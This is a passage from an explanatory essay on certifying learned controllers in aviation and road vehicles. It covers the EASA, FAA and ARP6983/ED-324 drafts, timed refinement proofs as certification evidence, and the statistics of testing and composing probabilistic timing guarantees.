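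This measurement is useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. Coverage could therefore reach 100% without any test at speeds above 130 km/h. A reviewer also cannot trace an individual parameter back to a requirement.

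Clavière and colleagues see a more basic problem. DO-178C requires proof that software behaves exactly as specified, but training doesn't guarantee that a network does, so the proof may be impossible because the claim is false. They also think engineers usually can't write a complete specification for a network. They therefore skip the requirements on individual items and verify the system as a whole.

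Timing is an exception to the second point. "Send a command within 55 ms of a detection" is a complete requirement that covers every image without defining what a pedestrian looks like. Requirements on a network's response time can therefore follow the traditional path from system to item, even if requirements on the content of its commands can't.

### The rules in December 2026

Most of the rules for learned components are still drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had not answered the comments by September, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The proposal contains general requirements, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation.

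EASA gives more detailed guidance in a series of concept papers. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026) that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people may not be present. An emergency controller that acts within 55 ms would fall in this category, since nobody could intervene in time. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA does not expect to approve systems that humans can't override until 2050.

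The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. One ballot on the standard had produced about 1,800 comments. The standard is still a draft and is now due on 31 December 2026, according to the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

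The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, compare the two authorities' approaches. The starting limits are similar:

| | EASA | ARP6983/ED-324 draft | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical level at first | C | C | starts with low levels, such as D |
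| Learning after deployment | not permitted | excluded | starts with models that no longer change |

So the controllers whose missed deadlines would be most dangerous are the ones these routes don't yet cover.

The ban on learning after deployment makes it easier to defend the certification argument's premise that the deployed controller is the one the engineers modelled. EASA says in the Halldale article that manufacturers must train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. It also expects them to monitor performance in service. For a controller with a deadline, this could include logging response times. If the slowest response rises from 44 to 49 ms over a year, the manufacturer is warned before any response exceeds the 50 ms limit. Monitoring can't replace the limit, though, because the first sign of trouble may be a late command.

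The authorities' published expectations concentrate on data, training and accuracy. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements, including expected error and sensitivity to small input changes. The six don't include response time. EASA's guidance affects timing indirectly. If the hardware or software that runs the network changes, the old certification doesn't automatically carry over, and the applicant has to analyse which objectives need a new assessment. For a hard deadline, the applicant would clearly have to determine the worst-case execution time again on a new chip.

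The draft standard treats graphics processors and memory as "random hardware", which suits a chip that breaks down unpredictably. A delay caused by two programs competing for memory doesn't fit this category, because it may recur every time those programs run together.

The draft also has a unit of composition, the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers assess it as a single entity. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that nobody can verify at the level of individual items whether the installed model still performs like the trained one. Engineers have to check this after integrating the model into its software or system, and timing analysis belongs at the same stage.

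For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the functional safety standard ISO 26262 for systems that contain AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that proposes letting several networks vote, was published the same year and applies across industries. It provides information but sets no requirements. Martín and colleagues point out that a highly critical task needs timing guarantees as well as accurate predictions.

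### Turning theorems into evidence

None of these documents has to mention timed automata for a refinement proof to be useful, because each part of the theory corresponds to something an authority already asks for:

| What the authority wants | What the theory supplies | What engineers must add |
|---|---|---|
| a requirement on the controller that traces back to the whole car | the quotient, or a simpler specification C that refines it | requirements on the content of commands |
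| evidence that the controller meets it | a check that the controller's model refines C | evidence that the model allows everything the real controller does |
| an argument that the parts add up | the theorem that composition preserves refinement | evidence that the parts don't interfere through shared hardware |
| an analysis of what a change affects | a check that the new controller refines C | a new timing analysis if the program or hardware has changed |

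The quotient provides unusually good traceability. A reviewer who asks why the controller has 55 ms can follow the calculation back to the 100 ms limit and the ranges of the other two components. If the brake unit's maker later needs 18 ms instead of 15, the same calculation gives the controller 52 ms.

In DO-178C, a "derived requirement" is one that engineers add during development and can't trace directly to a higher requirement. The 55 ms limit is derived in the ordinary sense, but not in this one. The rule that the controller may send only one command per detection is a derived requirement because the requirement on the whole car doesn't include it. Engineers have to report such additions to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who might notice, for example, that the rule prevents the controller from repeating a lost command.

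A refinement proof might also address one of the FAA's objections to the draft standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished product. A proof that the installed controller always responds within 50 ms is about the product, regardless of the training method.

No authority appears to have accepted a timed refinement proof for a learned controller. The FAA has approved a way of showing compliance for one neural network, in a Collins function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision, and a late suggestion would presumably do little harm. DO-178C doesn't require code coverage to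 be measured at level D, which also makes that level a convenient place to start.

Authorities accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how formal proofs can replace some tests, and Airbus had already used program proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380. For a learned controller, the step from the real network to the model in the proof is therefore a bigger obstacle than the use of a proof itself. Christensen and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each satisfy only some of the certification objectives.

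A shield would avoid much of this difficulty, because the proof of the deadline would then concern a small conventional program. The manufacturer would presumably then want to certify the network at a lower level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system. A shield provides a better reason, since the deadline no longer depends on the network, but the manufacturer would have to justify the reduction when it assigns the levels.

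The program that checks refinement also needs evidence that it works correctly. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. The same reasoning applies to a conventional tool like Ecdar, especially as its underlying definitions contained mistakes for thirteen years. The tool could output the set of state pairs that establishes refinement. A much smaller program could then confirm that every pair meets the three conditions, and the authority would have to trust only that smaller program.

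Certification rules already allow for an analysis of what a change affects. When the controller is retrained, the composition theorem gives a mathematical reason to end that analysis at the controller's interface, as long as the components don't interfere through shared hardware.

### Three billion hours of testing

A supplier that can't prove a time limit might offer test results instead. Suppose its controller makes 50 decisions a second, or 180,000 an hour, and one in a million is late. That is about one late decision every five and a half hours. If every late decision could cause a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow only about one late decision in 180 trillion.

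The bound for the warehouse robot's clean episodes has an equivalent for hours of testing. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability has to fall to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. Ten thousand test rigs running day and night would need 34 years. If a single failure occurred during the test, the required test time would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. After retraining, the count would restart from zero.

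Engineers can speed up tests of a network's outputs by running recorded images through it faster than they would arrive on the road. This helps less with response times, which they have to measure on the real hardware under realistic load. Even at 10 ms per decision, with no pause between decisions, the test would last about 170,000 years.

The formula also assumes that late decisions are independent, which is doubtful. A graphics processor that overheats may stay slow for minutes, so one late decision makes the next more likely. An average of 0.18 late decisions an hour could mean one every five and a half hours, or none for 100,000 hours and then 18,000 in a row. At 50 decisions a second, that run would leave the system without a command on time for six minutes. A test of 10,000 hours would probably miss the second pattern.

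Late decisions would be much easier to tolerate if they were independent of one another. Suppose the car is in danger only if three decisions in a row are late. If each decision independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being late, this would happen about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ times an hour, far below the limit. But an overheated chip that delays one decision might well delay the next two, and the calculation would then be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

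The test conditions also have to match those in use. Three billion hours of testing in a cool laboratory would provide little evidence of how the same chip performs in a car that has been parked in the sun all day.

### When every part is only probably on time

Engineers will often have a probability that a learned component meets its deadline, rather than a proof. Refinement can't use that probability, because the check only determines whether a delay is possible. A controller that is late once in a million runs therefore fails the check, as does one that is late in half of them.

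A probability can still be added outside the proof. Suppose the detector, the controller and the brake unit each have a probability of at most one in a million per obstacle of exceeding their time ranges. If all three stay within their ranges, the refinement proof applies and the car brakes in time. The probability that at least one exceeds its range is at most the sum, three in a million per obstacle, even if the failures are related.

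The weakness of this calculation is that a component's failure probability depends on its inputs. Take the detector that marks its detections "early" or "late", and suppose the controller exceeds its limit after 1% of the late ones and never after an early one:

| Detector | Share of detections marked late | Controller exceeds its limit |
|---|---|---|
| old | 1 in 10,000 | once in a million detections |
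| new | 1 in 100 | once in 10,000 detections |

Replacing a component with one that refines its specification preserves guarantees that hold in every case, but it doesn't preserve how often events occur. Both detectors respond in 20 to 30 ms, so the new one refines the old specification and may replace it, yet the unchanged controller now fails a hundred times as often.

The supplier could instead promise a failure probability that holds for any input the controller receives. Here that would be 1%, which holds with any detector but is 10,000 times worse than the rate with the old one. For a controller that works from camera images, nobody could calculate such a figure, because nobody could find the worst image.

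Multiplying failure probabilities is riskier than adding them, because it assumes the failures are independent. Suppose two networks detect pedestrians and each misses one in 10,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. But if a tenth of each network's mistakes come from low sun that makes both fail, they fail together at least once in 100,000 cases, which is at least a thousand times as often. A vote among different networks therefore helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

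Zheng and colleagues want contracts for learned components to include response times and to allow probabilities, since a plain yes or no rarely suits such components. They list combining different kinds of evidence as an open research problem. For the two detectors, a partial solution is to put the frequencies into the contracts. The controller would assume that at most one detection in 10,000 is late, and guarantee that it exceeds its limit after at most 1% of late detections. The new detector would then fail the check against its own contract before anyone installed it in a car.
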